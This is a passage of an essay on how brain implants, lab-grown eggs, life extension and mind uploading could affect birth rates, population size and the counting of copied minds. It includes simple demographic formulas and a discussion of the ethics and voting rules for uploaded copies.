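The proposed remedy can itself delay births. In June 2025 Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and went on to lead AI development at Meta, said on a podcast that he wanted to wait to have children until Neuralink or something similar worked. He reasoned that the brain is most adaptable in the first few years of life, so a child who grew up with an implant would learn to use it in ways no adult could.

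The wait could be long. Neuralink is only starting its first pivotal trial, in adults with ALS. A device for healthy babies would need separate evidence and would have to stay safe as the skull grew. Wang was 28 when he made the remark and would be 53 if such a device arrived in 2050. A woman of that age would almost certainly need donor eggs or eggs she had frozen earlier to conceive.

One man's plans don't move a birth rate, but demographers have a simple formula for what happens when many people postpone:

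fertility rate in a given year = children per woman in the end × (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is how many years mothers' average age at childbirth rises each year. If women will end up with 1.6 children each and *r* is 0.25, the annual rate falls to 1.6 × (1 − 0.25), or 1.2. Births recover when the postponement stops, except those that people put off until it was too late.

Genetic technology could instead raise the birth rate. If companies learned to make eggs from blood cells, women could have genetically related children well after their own eggs ran out, and people who had waited for an implant might still be able to become parents. Backers of the technique want it for selecting embryos, but it might do more for the birth rate than for intelligence. It would also make it safer to postpone having children, so more people would do so.

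Uploading may give people a reason not to have children. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) recounts a Silicon Valley dinner party where, according to one guest, the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their consciousness instead. This second-hand account of one host's remarks shows that the idea is circulating, but it is little evidence of how many people live by it.

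The host treats continuing oneself as a replacement for having children. This may persuade people who want children so that something of themselves will outlast them, but it makes no sense to those who want to meet somebody new.

### Long lives and copies as substitutes

A population can stay the same size with very few births if people live long enough. When births and deaths balance,

population = births per year × average length of life

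With 100 million births a year and lives of 80 years, the world has 8 billion people. If people lived 800 years, 10 million births a year would sustain that number. Children under 18 would then make up about 2% of the population instead of about 22%, and most people would spend most of their lives without a child nearby. Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of life extension whom Cruz quotes, described the choice as between "a high death rate and a low birth rate".

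Replacing births with much longer lives could meet some pronatalist aims but not others. There would be as many people to do the work and enjoy their lives, and families and churches could keep the same members for centuries. But newcomers would be rare, and a culture whose elders never died might stop changing.

Copying would keep numbers up even faster. Suppose engineers upload one woman and run a thousand copies. If each copy is conscious, they become a thousand subjects as soon as their experiences differ, and each can be happy or in pain without the others feeling it. Nobody could excuse hurting one because the other 999 were fine. Someone who wants more lives worth living would count them as a thousand lives. Copies that run in perfect step and never differ might be an exception, since some people would regard them as one experience with backups.

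As a source of new ideas, a thousand copies of one person are worth much less than a thousand births. Suppose a problem needs an insight that one person in a hundred would have. Among a thousand unrelated people, at least one will almost certainly have it. If the insight depends entirely on the mind a person starts with, there is only a 1% chance that any of a thousand copies of one randomly chosen person will have it. Real copies would do better as their different experiences made them less alike.

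The thousand copies would also do little for a family or a culture. They would share one set of parents and one version of their language, and as digital copies they would have no genes to pass on. If the woman were the last speaker of her dialect, copying her would keep it in use, but every speaker would have learned it from the same grandmother.

An electoral system would need a rule for counting a thousand copies of one uploaded person. If each copy is a new citizen with a vote, whoever can afford the most hardware can win an election. If all thousand share one vote, each copy has almost no say, even though the copies may want different things. Giving them a full right to life but a limited share of votes might avoid both results, though it would end the assumption that every adult citizen counts equally.

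Uploads could come closer to having children if they could start a digital mind as an infant and raise it. It would have its own memories from the start and could turn out quite unlike its parents. Engineers would have to emulate a growing brain, which takes more than a scan of an adult, and someone would have to spend years raising the child. An employer who could copy a trained worker in seconds would have no commercial reason to pay for that, so such children would exist only if uploads wanted them and had the time and money to raise them.
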